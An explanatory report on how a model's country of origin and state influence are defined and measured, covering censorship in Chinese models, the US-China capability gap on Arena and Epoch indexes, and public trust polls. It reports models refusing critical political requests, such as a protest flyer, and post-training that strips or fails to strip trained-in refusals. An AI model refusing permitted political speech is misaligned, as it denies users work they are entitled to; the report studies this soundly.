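# Where leading AI models are developed, and how their country of origin affects judgements of political risk

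## What counts as a model's country of origin, and what counts as state influence?

A large language model is a computer program that learns patterns from a very large amount of text and uses them to write answers, computer code or other text on request. Companies in the United States and China develop most of the leading models, so people who call a model authoritarian, or say that it spreads a government's propaganda, usually have one of those two countries in mind. Checking such a charge requires defining what it means for a model to come from a country and what it means for a state to have influenced it, and both definitions are less obvious than they look.

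### Making and serving a model

The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026), a survey of the science by more than 100 independent experts, divides model development into stages, sometimes carried out by different organisations. Developers first collect training data, largely from the internet, then delete duplicates, filter out harmful material and try to balance topics and languages. Pre-training then takes weeks or months on tens of thousands of specialised chips or more. Using billions or trillions of examples, the model learns to predict the next fragment of text, as an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the strengths of the connections inside the network to improve the predictions. These strengths are the model's weights, and a finished model is essentially a very large file of them. Pre-training produces a "base model", which can continue a text but does not yet behave like an assistant.

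The model gets that behaviour from post-training, in which developers train the base model on examples of good answers, then reward the answers that human raters prefer, including refusals where the developer wants them. Lin (2026) points out in *Six misconceptions about large language models* that post-training changes the same weights that hold the model's knowledge and skills, rather than adding a filter over a neutral core. Two models that share a base can therefore behave quite differently, and nobody can simply remove the later training.

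A model's host is the organisation that runs it by loading its weights onto computers and connecting them to a chat window or some other product. The host may also add run-time controls, meaning hidden instructions that precede every conversation and filters that block certain requests or answers. The weights stay fixed while the model answers. If the weights are closed, the developer hosts the model or chooses who does. If they are open, meaning the developer has published them, anyone with enough hardware can host, retrain or rename the model. A developer can also copy a model's behaviour without copying its weights through distillation, which means training a "student" model on the outputs of a stronger "teacher".

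### Five points where a government can act

State influence means any effect, intended or not, that a government has on what a model says or may be used for. Censorship is narrower. Pan and Xu (2026), in *Political censorship in large language models originating from China*, define it as content restrictions that a government mandates and companies are compelled to carry out.

State influence takes the least effort and leaves the fewest traces when it comes through training data. Pan and Xu point out that decades of censorship in China have removed much writing about protests from the Chinese-language web, so training data collected from it has the same gaps. Widely used training data also contains official positions. All of this can happen without any official contacting the developer, even if the developer is in another country. A regulator can also directly tell a company which sources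 to drop.

In post-training, a company under government orders can teach a model to refuse a question or give an approved answer. *Bilingual Bias in Large Language Models* (2026) gives a reason to think some Chinese restrictions are added at this stage. The refusals of DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model with open weights, persist across languages and carry over to models distilled from it. A filter on DeepSeek's own service could not cause this.

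Run-time controls are the easiest to add and remove because they need no training. They are applied by the provider that serves the model, so a blocked answer may be no evidence of how the model itself behaves. *InfoOps Bench* (2026), which tests how models respond to requests for propaganda, separates censorship by the provider from refusal by the model.

A model's terms of use are less visible to ordinary users. The Oversight Board's *Are LLMs Stifling Political Speech?* (2026), a study by the body that reviews Meta's content decisions, notes that Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google DeepMind, Meta, xAI and OpenAI all instruct users not to break local laws. These terms therefore forbid insulting a king wherever local law does. A government that buys AI services can also negotiate the terms, for itself or for others.

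The last point is legal or financial power over the developer: licences, security reviews, fines, shareholdings, subsidies and large contracts. The House Homeland Security Committee (2026), in a joint report with the select committee on the Chinese Communist Party, describes leading Chinese developers that sustain heavy losses with help from state investment funds, state-owned shareholders and subsidised computing. The committees' Republican chairmen were arguing for restrictions when they published the report, but whether a company has state money can be checked. That money gives the state leverage, which has an effect only through the other four points.

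These five differ in how far they reach. Any effect a government had through training data or post-training is in the weights, so it is present on every computer that runs them. A filter applies only where the host has installed it. Legal power over a developer cannot alter a copy that someone abroad has already downloaded, though it can shape the next version. Testing DeepSeek's own app is therefore different from testing DeepSeek's weights on an American server. The Oversight Board took the second approach, testing ten models through Google's and Microsoft's cloud services, mostly on machines in the United States, with the clouds' optional safety filters switched off. Because it did not use DeepSeek's servers in China, a filter there cannot explain its findings.

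### Four meanings of "country of origin"

A model's origin can mean where its developer is based, where its weights come from, where it is hosted or which country's law applies. For an American using ChatGPT, all four are the United States, so there is no need to distinguish them. With open-weight models, they can differ. Unless otherwise specified, a model's country of origin means the country where its developer is based.

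Composer 2 shows that a model's developer and its base model can come from different countries. Cursor, a coding tool from the American company Anysphere, launched Composer 2 in March 2026 as a product of its own research. VentureBeat's *Cursor’s Composer 2 was secretly built on a Chinese AI model* reported that the announcement did not mention the base model, Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from the Chinese start-up Moonshot AI. Within hours, a user found Kimi K2.5's name by intercepting the tool's network traffic. According to Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026), engineers compared candidate base models on coding knowledge and running costs, picked Kimi K2.5, continued its pre-training on mostly code, and then rewarded it for solving simulated programming tasks. A Cursor vice-president said the Chinese base accounted for about a quarter of the computing behind the final model,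 as eWeek's *Cursor AI Admits Composer 2 Was Built on Moonshot’s Kimi Tech* (2026) reported. In a statement reproduced by the programmer Willison (2026), Moonshot said that Cursor used Kimi through the platform of Fireworks AI, an American hosting company, under an authorised commercial partnership.

Composer 2's developer could be considered Chinese or American, because Moonshot, based in China, trained the original weights and Cursor, based in the United States, then changed them through substantial further training. The model's host is American. Cursor and Fireworks are subject to American law, while Moonshot, whose choices shaped the base model, is subject to Chinese law. Calling Composer 2 simply "Chinese" or "American" therefore leaves out some of these facts.

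The example also shows why the distinction matters for state influence. Filters on Moonshot's own service don't affect Cursor's users, but political tendencies from Moonshot's training could survive because Cursor trained for code and had no reason to look for them. The one-quarter figure doesn't show how likely this is, because it measures only computing. A small amount of post-training can change what a model says about Taiwan, while a vast amount of training on code may not. The practical effect is probably slight for a programming assistant.

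Beijing also has limited control over such a product. The Jamestown Foundation's *Beijing Signals Tiered Governance of Open Weight Models* says that Chinese government and military users who have a model's weights don't depend on a foreign provider that could cut off access. The same is true of an American company that has the weights of a Chinese model, though it could still lose access to later versions. The House Homeland Security Committee cites reports that Beijing has considered restricting overseas access to its most advanced models, and it notes that new licences require some large commercial users to negotiate separate agreements.

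Perplexity, an American search company, post-trained the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 "to remove Chinese Communist Party censorship", according to its *R1 1776* page. It tested the result on more than a thousand sensitive examples and was satisfied. In *Discovering Forbidden Topics in Language Models*, Rager, Wendler and colleagues (2025) examined a smaller model of the same name, which began as Meta's Llama and was trained further by DeepSeek and then by Perplexity. They found that refusals in line with the Party's positions came back when the model ran in a compressed form. Removing refusals may not be enough, since *Uncensored Is Not Unbiased* (2026) finds that versions altered to stop refusing can still be biased about Taiwan. Meta and Perplexity are American and DeepSeek is Chinese, so no single country describes the smaller model's origin.

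Ordinary products can be even harder to label. Airbnb runs customised versions of Alibaba's Qwen models on servers in the United States and has paid no Chinese developer, according to IANS's *US lawmakers warn of dependence on Chinese AI* (2026), so spending figures would miss the connection. Qwen is one of 13 models that Airbnb uses, according to the Lowy Institute's *The quiet rise of Chinese AI inside Western companies*. Distillation, in which one model is trained on another's outputs, also makes a model's origin harder to label. The House committees write that federal investigators found major Chinese developers had used fraudulent accounts to harvest the outputs of American models and replicate their capabilities, which would put American models' answers into the training data of Chinese models.

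### "Authoritarian" and "fascist"

Political scientists mostly use "authoritarian" to describe a way of ruling. Juan Linz developed the classic account in the 1960s by studying Franco's Spain. He described regimes that tolerate limited pluralism, lack an elaborate guiding ideology and generally do without mass mobilisation. In these regimes, a leader or small group holds power within limits that are vague on paper but fairly predictable in practice.

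*Digital Fascism and Digital Capitalism* (Fuchs, 2026) collects several of the many definitions of fascism. The historian Roger Griffin defines its core as "palingenetic ultranationalism", an extreme nationalism built on the idea that the nation must be reborn. Robert Paxton, also a historian, defines fascism by how fascists behave. In his account, they are obsessed with their community's decline or humiliation. They form a mass party of nationalist militants, work uneasily with traditional elites, abandon democratic liberties, and use violence without legal or ethical restraint to cleanse the nation at home and expand it abroad.

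Fascism adds a myth of national rebirth to the authoritarianism Linz describes. It also mobilises a mass following, whereas Linz's authoritarian rulers are content if people stay out of politics. The two also differ in their attitude to violence. According to Fuchs, authoritarians use it as an instrument, but fascists glorify it and build their politics on it.

Scholars disagree about what defines fascism. Roger Eatwell's minimal definition includes charismatic leadership and a "third way" beyond capitalism and socialism, while the philosopher Jason Stanley stresses nationalism in the service of domination. Fuchs, who writes in the Marxist tradition of the Frankfurt School, objects that all these accounts neglect the economy and so cannot explain why fascist movements tend to grow in economic crises, or why they found allies among conservatives. He also uses "authoritarianism" differently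 from Linz, applying it to individuals and groups as well as regimes, and requiring nationalism, a division of the world into friends and enemies, and militant patriarchy. He puts one-party rule under a separate heading, autocracy. A government that is plainly authoritarian by Linz's definition can therefore be hard to classify as authoritarian by Fuchs's.

Most of this dispute does not affect what one can conclude from a model's answers. A model's refusal to discuss a massacre may be evidence of censorship, which authoritarian states practise, but it is not enough to show fascism under any of these definitions.

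### A rule, a difference, a cause

Claims about state influence come in three strengths, and writers often slide from the weakest to the strongest without noticing.

The weakest claim of state influence is that a rule or pressure exists. It needs support from a document or a witness, such as a statute, an order, a contract, a regulator's report or testimony about a threat. China's requirement that public AI services uphold "core socialist values" easily meets this standard. State shareholdings and subsidies also count. Such evidence shows what a government wants or could enforce, but not what any particular model says.

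The stronger claim that answers differ between models requires measurement. Researchers have to put the same questions to several models, repeat them because answers vary from one attempt to the next, and record the version, the language and the host. They also need ordinary questions for comparison, as *InfoOps Bench* shows. It tested 50 claims that were critical of China but factually grounded, and compared the results with requests on harmless political topics. Claude Opus 5, an American model, complied with 83% of the critical claims and 70% of the harmless requests. Someone who saw only its refusals on harmless political topics could have mistaken general caution about politics for a political filter.

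The strongest claim is that the rule caused the difference, and supporting it requires ruling out other explanations. Chinese models might refuse more because they learned from different text, because their customers want other things, or because their engineering is weaker. To test these possibilities, Pan and Xu asked models from inside and outside China the same questions in Chinese and in English. The gap between languages within each model was much smaller than the gap between the two groups of models, so the language of the training text cannot fully explain the difference. The gap between the groups also shrank on less sensitive topics, which counts against weak engineering as the main explanation. One Chinese model that predated the 2023 rules refused much less often than later ones, but a single early model is not enough for a before-and-after comparison. Pan and Xu state that their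 study does not establish a causal link.

That caution seems right, even though compliance with government demands is the most likely explanation of the results. Companies in China operated under censorship long before there were rules for AI, and habits formed then could produce the same refusals. That would still be state influence, but the 2023 rules would not be its cause. Better evidence would come from inside a company, such as an instruction to staff, a set of training examples with a regulator's demand attached, or copies of a model's weights from before and after an ordered change.

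A model's own explanation for refusing a request does not count as evidence of state influence. Google's Gemini 3 Pro declined a request for a protest flyer against the King of Thailand, citing the laws against insulting the monarchy. The Oversight Board, which ran that test, warns that such explanations do not reliably show why a model behaved as it did. The ten models it tested refused 34% of requests for critical flyers and poems about countries that punish criticism of the authorities, compared with 14% for countries that do not. The Board says it cannot determine the cause, which might be training data, post-training, deliberate restrictions or a mixture of them.

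Developers' own choices also affect how models answer political questions. Anthropic says it trains its Claude models to be politically even-handed, and xAI says it aims to maximise the user's control. In the Board's test, Claude models often declined to give a yes-or-no opinion on a leader, while xAI's Grok 4 Fast almost never did. The Board attributes differences of this kind mainly to developers' choices. If an owner tells his engineers to make a model share his politics, the model may be heavily slanted and users may have good reason to object, but this is not state influence because no government has acted. A slant counts as state influence only if it traces back to something a government did, such as passing a law, making a payment, issuing a threat or scripting the news. Cases are harder to classify when companies guess what officials would like and supply it unasked. This is state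 influence if the company acts out of fear of the government's power, but not if its owner is simply enthusiastic about the government, even though the model's answers could be identical in both cases.

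## Where are the leading models developed, and how is that counted?

American companies develop the most capable AI models, and Chinese companies develop most of the others near the top. As of early December 2026, the strongest models on general release are Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra and Google's Gemini 4. xAI and Meta, also American, build large models too. The leading Chinese developers are DeepSeek (V4 Pro), Moonshot AI (Kimi K3), Z.ai (formerly Zhipu AI; GLM-5.3), Alibaba (the Qwen family) and ByteDance (the Seed family). *Why China's AI bench is harder to beat than any single lab* (Gul, 2026) contrasts three American "frontier champions" with a changing group of dozens of Chinese developers.

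The size of the American lead depends on the measure. Figures published in 2026 include 2.7%, 6%, four months and eight months. China is ahead on downloads of open-weight models.

### Notable models

The *AI Index Report 2026* (2026), a yearly survey by Stanford University's Institute for Human-Centered AI (HAI), is the most widely quoted count. For 2025 it lists 50 notable models from the United States, 30 from China, 5 from South Korea, and one each from Canada, France, Hong Kong and the United Kingdom. Three companies account for 42 of the year's 95 models: OpenAI (19), Google (12) and Alibaba (11). Anthropic follows with 7 and xAI with 5, then DeepSeek, South Korea's LG AI Research and Tsinghua University in Beijing with 4 each. Companies working alone made 87 of the 95 models, and universities working alone made one.

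These figures come from a list kept by Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI development. Its curators pick models by hand because they advanced the state of the art, mattered historically or attracted many citations. Stanford HAI warns that the list is not a census. Each model on it counts once, whether it is a company's flagship or a small specialised system, so frequent releases raise a developer's total.

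A model counts toward a country's total if at least one author of the paper introducing it works at an institution there. A paper with authors in Beijing and California therefore adds one model to each country's total. The origin of the model's weights doesn't affect the count, so Cursor's Composer 2 would presumably count as American despite its Chinese base model.

A single developer can be hard to assign to one country. One Epoch AI table lists Google DeepMind's Gemini 3 Pro under both the United States and the United Kingdom, where DeepMind has its headquarters, but a later table lists it under the United States alone. The AI Index must also have counted most of Google's models as American only, because it credits Google with 12 models in 2025 and the United Kingdom with only one. Counting Gemini models under both countries would leave the American total unchanged but make the United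 Kingdom a much larger producer.

The previous year's edition, Stanford HAI's *Artificial Intelligence Index Report 2025* (2025), acknowledged that the curators may also miss models from countries that get less coverage.

### How output fell while the printed numbers rose

The 2026 edition reports that fewer notable models came out in 2025 than in 2024 in every major area. But its new figures of 50 models for the United States and 30 for China look like strong growth when compared with the previous edition's 2024 figures of 40 and 15.

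This is because Epoch keeps adding older models to its list. The 2025 edition used a copy of the database from 17 March 2025, and the 2026 edition used one from 12 February 2026. Between the two editions, the 2024 total in the chart of models by type of access rose from 61 to 98. The 2025 total of 95 is slightly below that revised figure.

The 2026 edition does not give the revised 2024 figures for each country. If output really fell in both the United States and China, their revised 2024 counts must be above 50 and 30 respectively, which is consistent with a total of 98. South Korea's apparent jump from one model to five could be real growth or partly a result of the revision.

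Revisions can also lower a total. The 2018 total was 51 in the old chart and 37 in the new one, so the curators must have removed or reclassified some models as well as adding others.

The count for the newest year is the most likely to grow, because curators need time to find models and papers need time to collect citations. The 2025 figures may already be out of date. Stanford HAI's web summary of the same chapter, *Research and Development* (2026), lists 59 American and 35 Chinese models for 2025. The institute does not explain why these numbers differ from the chapter's, but the summary presumably uses a later copy of the database.

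The ratio between the countries changed less than the totals, since both versions give about 1.7 American models for each Chinese one. A fair comparison over time would use each year's early count, before the additions. For 2023, *The Global AI Vibrancy Tool* (2024) gives 61 American models and 15 Chinese, about four to one. The early count for 2024 was 40 American and 15 Chinese, or 2.7 to one. China seems to be catching up in numbers, although part of the change could come from curators getting better at finding Chinese models.

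### Training runs, computing power and chips

Epoch also lists every model whose training used more than 10²³ arithmetic operations, regardless of whether anyone considers it notable. Training at that scale costs at least hundreds of thousands of dollars. Our World in Data's *Cumulative number of large-scale AI systems by country since 2019* uses this list to give national totals. Epoch's researchers searched leaderboards and news in other languages, especially Chinese sources, but they may still have missed secret models. The country again depends on the authors' affiliations, so one model can count for several countries.

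The threshold is now very low. Epoch AI estimates that xAI's Grok 4, released in July 2025, took 5 × 10²⁶ operations to train, which is 5,000 times the minimum. A model that just qualifies adds as much to its country's total as Grok 4 does. The list is therefore better for showing how many countries can train a fairly large model than for showing which countries lead.

The size of the largest training runs is a better measure of the lead. Epoch estimates that Alibaba's Qwen3-Max took 1.5 × 10²⁵ operations to train, about one thirty-third as many as Grok 4. Epoch labels both estimates speculative, and Stanford HAI cautions that nobody can fully confirm the American advantage because American developers have stopped reporting their figures. Even if the estimates are off by a good deal, though, Grok 4's training run would still be larger.

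The United States also leads China in AI spending and revenue. Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies* puts Anthropic's spending on computing at nearly $10 billion in the third quarter of 2026. It also estimates that China's six leading AI firms together earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic do. In *Inside the AI Index*, Lynch (2026) reports that private investment in AI in 2025 was $285.9 billion in the United States and $12.4 billion in China. Lynch adds that the Chinese figure probably understates what China spends, because state-backed investment funds also put money into AI.

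The number of data centres in a country is a poor substitute for any of these measures, because it doesn't reflect the size of each centre or what its machines do. The AI Index counts 5,427 in the United States, 529 in Germany, 523 in the United Kingdom and 449 in China, yet Germany is not thought to have more computing power for AI than China.

Both countries also depend on Taiwan for their chips. American companies such as Nvidia and AMD design most of the leading AI chips but do not make them. Stanford HAI reports that the Taiwan Semiconductor Manufacturing Company (TSMC) makes almost all of them, including Nvidia's Blackwell series. The fast memory beside the processors comes mainly from SK Hynix and Samsung in South Korea and Micron in the United States. TSMC's expansion in the United States began operating in 2025, and China's Huawei supplies a small but growing share of the world's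 AI computing power.

A war or blockade around Taiwan would therefore hold back American developers as well as Chinese ones. This dependence lets outsiders influence who can train a large model, but not what the model will answer. The United States already uses this kind of influence by restricting chip exports to China. Ahmed (2026), in *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat as models may fall behind*, names export controls as one reason Chinese models may end up as much as nine months behind.

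### Open weights

China leads in models that anyone can download. *The ATOM Report* (Lambert and Brand, 2026) tracked about 1,500 open language models, mostly through downloads from Hugging Face, the main website for sharing them. Chinese models passed American ones in total downloads by August 2025, and by March 2026 they were more than 400 million ahead.

The leading Chinese open-weight models are also more capable than the leading American ones. On Epoch's capability index, which combines scores from many tests, Kimi K2.6 scored about 152 in spring 2026, while OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, from August 2025, scored about 141. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) judged that Z.ai's GLM-5.2 was probably the most capable open-weight model when it came out.

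This lead partly reflects business strategy. Nearly all leading Chinese models are open, as Epoch AI notes, while the best American ones are closed and so do not appear in download counts. Downloads also indicate only roughly how much a model is used, because an automated system may fetch the same file thousands of times, and a single copy may serve millions of people or nobody.

For questions about state influence, though, open weights may matter more than ranking first on a test, because other companies' products, such as Composer 2, can be built on them and inherit the developer's training. A slightly better closed model does not spread this way, although its developer may have far more users of its own.

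### Months behind

Another approach is to measure how long ago American models could do what Chinese models can do now. This requires a single scale for models evaluated on different tests. The Epoch Capabilities Index provides one using item response theory, a method taken from school examinations. The method estimates each model's ability and each test's difficulty together, so a good result on a hard test counts for more than the same result on an easy one. Epoch fixed the scale by setting Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150.

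Epoch AI then measures how far behind Chinese models are on each day by finding the last date when the best American model scored no higher than the best Chinese model does that day. It treats scores within one point as equal. From 2023 to the end of 2025, every model at the top of the index was American, and Chinese models were seven months behind on average and never less than four. The gap reached 14 months in May 2024, when a Chinese model first passed GPT-4, which OpenAI had released in March 2023.

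Newer results for 2026 range from about four months to eight:

- Epoch AI found that from January to May 2026 the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones. The comparison is by openness rather than country, but the leading open models were Chinese and the leading closed ones American.
- CAISI (2026) put DeepSeek V4 Pro about eight months behind in spring 2026, roughly level with GPT-5.
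- scaling01 (2026), in *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?*, calculated a preliminary Epoch score for Kimi K3 the day after its announcement in July, and got a gap of four to five months.
- In October, Epoch AI found the best open-weight model for cyber tasks, GLM-5.3, six to seven months behind the closed frontier.

Gaps in points and gaps in months don't convert at a fixed rate. Epoch AI's four-month lag corresponds to an average difference of 8 points. According to Epoch, the frontier has risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, and at that rate 8 points would take about seven months. The estimates of four and seven months probably differ because progress comes in jumps. When a new American model raises the top score by several points, the gap in points widens at once, but the gap in months grows only as time passes.

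All of these figures describe the past. Chinese developers could need longer to reach today's American level. The fastest-improving ones would need almost nine months to match Anthropic's Mythos Preview, released in April 2026, according to a projection by scaling01.

The choice of tests matters at least as much as the method. CAISI found that V4 Pro was about level with the best American models on the tests DeepSeek chose to report, but did much worse on tests CAISI had committed to in advance, some of them unpublished. V4 Pro scored 44% on a private programming test and 46% on private abstract puzzles, while GPT-5.5 scored 78% and 79%. The gap was much smaller on GPQA Diamond, a well-known science test, where V4 Pro scored 90% and GPT-5.5 scored 96%. Private tests are better evidence because developers can prepare for published ones, deliberately or not.

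CAISI has an interest in the outcome, however. NIST, its parent agency, says its role includes work to "secure and advance American leadership in AI", and President Trump's AI Action Plan directs it to evaluate Chinese models. CAISI's estimate is at the high end but close to the long-run average from Epoch, which is independent of the government. Britain also took part in a later check, *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026), which placed Kimi K3 significantly below the newest leading models on cyber tasks.

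### The 2.7% gap

The claim that China has caught up is based largely on a different kind of test. Visitors to a website called Arena ask a question, see answers from two unnamed models and vote for the one they prefer. Arena turns the votes into scores that work like chess ratings. In March 2026 the top American model, Claude Opus 4.6, had 1,503 points, and the top Chinese model, ByteDance's Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview, had 1,464. Stanford HAI reported the 39-point difference as a lead of 2.7% and concluded that the gap between the two countries had "effectively closed".

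The percentage means almost nothing, although the arithmetic is right (39 is 2.7% of 1,464). Only differences between scores matter in a rating system of this kind, because the starting level is arbitrary. If Arena had added 1,000 points to every model's score, the scores would be 2,503 and 2,464 and the lead would be 1.6%. If it had subtracted 1,000 points, the lead would be 8.4%, even though every voter had made the same choices. Temperatures in Celsius have the same problem, which is why 20 degrees is not twice as hot as 10.

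The percentage also depends on which score is used as the divisor. The AI Index gives the top closed model's lead over the top open one as 3.3% in one place and 3.4% in another. The lead is 49 points in both cases, which is 3.3% of the higher score and 3.4% of the lower.

Under the standard formula for chess ratings, a model that is *d* points ahead should win a share of votes equal to 1 / (1 + 10^(−*d*/400)). For a 39-point lead this gives 55.6%, so people would prefer the American model to the Chinese one in about 56 of 100 comparisons. The same formula can be applied to other gaps in the AI Index.

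| Leader and rival on Arena | Points apart | Lead as printed | Expected share of votes for the leader |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 and Vicuna-13B (best closed and open models, May 2023) | 174 | 15.2% | 73% |
| OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek-R1 (February 2025) | 5 | 0.4% | 51% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and Dola-Seed-2.0 Preview (March 2026) | 39 | 2.7% | 56% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 and GLM-5 (best closed and open models, March 2026) | 49 | 3.3% or 3.4% | 57% |

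So the gap was small in March 2026, though larger than in February 2025. Stanford HAI writes that American and Chinese models have "traded places" at the top several times since early 2025. It also says that DeepSeek briefly surpassed the best American models on Arena, though the scores it prints for February 2025 show DeepSeek-R1 five points behind. The State of AI Report, an investor-run project, reported in mid-2026 that Chinese models had reached Arena's top five but that none had taken and held first place.

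Arena also has weaknesses. In a 2025 analysis cited by Stanford HAI, Singh and colleagues argue that developers can test several versions of a model on the site without the public seeing all the results. They also found that training a model on Arena data improves its performance on tests derived from Arena. A high rank may therefore partly reflect preparation for Arena.

Other published percentages for the gap do not form a single series. *China narrows the AI gap with the US to a record-low 6%* (2026) reports Bloomberg Intelligence's estimates of 9% in May 2026 and a "record-low" 6% in June. Stanford's figure for March was 2.7%, so 6% could be a record low in June only if the two figures use different scales. In October, *China narrowing AI gap with US* (2026), published by the Chinese state-owned newspaper China Daily, gave a figure of around 3%, again the lowest on record. Quartz (2026)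 reported Stanford's 2.7% as "2.7 percentage points", which wrongly implies a difference in the share of test questions answered correctly.

CAISI's scale, which also resembles a chess rating, gives GPT-5.5 1,260 points and DeepSeek V4 Pro 800. That 460-point gap means GPT-5.5 has more than ten times DeepSeek's odds of solving a given task. Dividing the scores, as Stanford did, would misleadingly put the American model 57.5% ahead.

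### How both claims can be true

The same two models can support both the claim that the gap between the US and China has closed and the claim that China is seven months behind. Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 on 5 February 2026, and Z.ai released GLM-5 six days later. Claude led by 49 points on Arena, which implies that people would prefer its answer 57% of the time, close to even. On Epoch's index, Claude scored 155.3 and GLM-5 scored 146.6, a difference of a little over seven months at the frontier's usual pace of 14 points a year. The margins of error on the two Epoch scores just overlap, so the true figure could be much smaller or larger.

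Arena and Epoch measure different things. Both models in an Arena comparison can probably handle most of what people ask a chatbot, and when they can, the vote depends on tone, layout and taste. Epoch's index includes problems that the weaker model often fails to solve. A person who wants help with a letter may not notice a seven-month lag, but the lag could matter a great deal to someone who wants a model to find flaws in software or do advanced mathematics.

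The same split appeared with Kimi K3. In July 2026, Axios' *China's open-weight Kimi model stuns AI world with frontier-level results* (2026) reported that the model had tied on Arena's text ranking with GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had launched a week earlier. It also beat every American model at building the visible parts of websites. According to scaling01, it still trailed the seven-month-old GPT-5.2 Pro in Epoch's tests of advanced mathematics. But scaling01 put it only about a month and a half behind on the Artificial Analysis index, which gives most of its weight to shorter coding jobs and to tasks that a model carries out step by step with tools.

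All of these comparisons use released models. If American companies hold back their most capable systems for longer than Chinese companies do, as scaling01 suspects, the real gap is wider than public tests can measure. Forecasts differ as much as the measurements do. By extending past trends, scaling01 projected that Chinese models would overtake American ones in late 2027 on the Artificial Analysis index, but never on Epoch's index.

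## Do people and governments judge a model by its country?

People judge AI models by country when pollsters ask. In a 2026 poll of 15 countries, respondents trusted models from their own country most and American models more than Chinese ones, although most of those countries saw China as the leader. Origin has less effect on what people do. Most people who said they distrusted American models used them anyway, and in an experiment the same year, the same chatbot was about equally persuasive to Americans whether it was labelled American or Chinese. Governments have been more willing to act on origin. Those outside China have mostly cited fears about who can access users' data, and only occasionally what a model says.

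### Who people think is ahead

Public First, a London polling consultancy, surveyed more than 18,000 people in 15 countries and published the results in June 2026. The countries included Canada, Germany, Japan and the United States as well as Brazil, India, Indonesia and Nigeria, but not China. In 11 of them, more people saw China than the United States as the leader in AI. The exceptions were Japan, India, Vietnam and the United States (Dahlkamp, 2026, *People around the world see a winner on AI*, POLITICO). Only 23% of Germans put the United States ahead.

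Press accounts disagree about how large China's lead was. The Next Web's *The world thinks China is winning the AI race* describes "a clear majority" in all 11 countries. Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce's *China's AI models lead the global race but lack in trust* gives a figure of at least 40% for Canada, Britain and France, which suggests that not all three were majorities. Respondents could also answer "don't know", as a quarter of Americans did according to Futurism, so China could lead a country without a majority. China came first in all 11 countries, but probably with less than half the answers in some of them.

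Some coverage also reported opinion as fact. The headline of Chen (2026), *China’s AI outpaces global rivals but trails in trust, survey shows*, presents China's lead as real, but the poll measured only what people believed. American models led on most capability tests at the time. Respondents may have been thinking of other strengths, for example low prices or free downloads, for which China's reputation is better deserved.

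Two polls of Americans produced very different results on which country is ahead in AI. Public First found that 51% thought the United States was ahead and 24% thought China was. Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026), a survey of 3,488 adults in late June, found that 12% said the United States was more advanced and 36% said China was. Another 18% called the two equal and 33% were not sure.

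Pew's extra option of "equally advanced" cannot fully explain the difference between the two polls. Without it, some of the people who chose it would have picked a country, so both countries' shares should rise or stay the same. In Public First's poll, the American share is 39 points higher than in Pew's, but the Chinese share is 12 points lower. The rest of the difference must come from the wording of the question, the questions before it or the choice of respondents. Pew's figures are easier to check because it publishes its questions and method and uses a standing panel that represents American adults, but neither poll alone is enough to establish what Americans think.

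Pew Research Center also found that chatbot users and non-users were equally likely to believe that China leads in AI (36% of each group), though users were less likely to be unsure. Women were more likely than men to put China ahead (41% against 31%). Republicans were more likely than Democrats to say that the United States leads (17% against 9%) and that it was extremely or very important for their country to lead (54% against 34%).

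### Whose models people trust

Public First also asked people which countries' models they trusted. It calculated net trust, the percentage who trusted a country's models minus the percentage who distrusted them. According to the Flanders-China Chamber of Commerce, Japan came first with +22, the United States second with +16, and China tenth with −8.

Japan's high score suggests that many respondents were rating the country rather than its models. Japanese developers make hardly any of the leading models, so probably few people elsewhere have used a Japanese one. A reputation for reliable cars and electronics, or the absence of any dispute with Japan, may be enough to explain the score.

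The Next Web reports that China drew both strong trust and strong distrust, which its net trust score of −8 doesn't show. A country would score −8 if 40% of people trusted it and 48% distrusted it, or if 5% trusted it and 13% distrusted it, but it would have far more potential customers in the first case.

China was also at a slight disadvantage because people favour their own country's models and the survey did not poll people in China. This could not explain much of its 24-point deficit to the United States. If the 15 countries are weighted equally, and net trust in American models is 60 points higher among Americans than elsewhere, including Americans raises the average for American models by only 4 points.

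What people say about trusting a model is a poor guide to which model they will use. Of people surveyed outside the United States, 19% said they did not trust American models, but most of them were using ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini. They may have had no good alternative, or they may have been willing to ask an American chatbot for a recipe but not to give it their medical records.

More than three-quarters of Public First's respondents said it was important to keep their data in their own country. That preference is more about where a model is hosted than who developed it. A Canadian's data can stay in Canada if they use a Chinese model hosted there, but not if they use an American model hosted in Virginia. People who also want a domestic developer have far fewer options, and in most countries they have no frontier model to choose.

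British research suggests another reason why replacing a foreign brand with a domestic one might not satisfy people. Diffusion's *UK AI Compass*, which combines a survey with focus groups, found people wary of letting a few Silicon Valley companies shape Britain's future according to those companies' values. They also wanted a say in which values developers build in, which "a British logo on the same model" would not give them. The digital sovereignty chapter of the accompanying *UK AI Compass Report* says that talk of American dominance motivates people, while talk of China polarises them. A poll that asks Britons only whether they prefer American or Chinese models would not capture these attitudes.

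### Trust in AI generally

Surveys about AI as a whole cannot show what people think of one country's models. *AI Optimism Globally Widespread Despite Uneven Use* (Diego-Rosell, 2026), a Gallup study of 37 countries, found that optimism outweighed concern overall, but that people in Western countries were highly worried. Those people could rate every model poorly, including models from their own country, without having any view about where the developer is based.

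Trust in particular companies is a closer, though still indirect, measure of whether people judge a model by its country. Morning Consult, an American polling firm, asks people in more than 40 countries whether they trust individual AI brands to do the right thing. Its *AI Trust Report 2026* (Laughlin, 2026) finds distrust concentrated in rich English-speaking countries. Simple hostility to foreigners cannot explain this, because the United States is one of those countries and most well-known brands are American. The Next Web's *Half of Americans now use AI chatbots* (2026) reports that, in Pew's survey of 5,119 American adults, 59% did not trust companies to manage AI responsibly and 67% did not trust the government to regulate it.

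### Which governments people trust to regulate AI

Pew has also asked people around the world whether they trust particular governments to regulate AI. Their answers may differ from their views of those countries' models. For example, someone can trust China to regulate AI but prefer to use ChatGPT.

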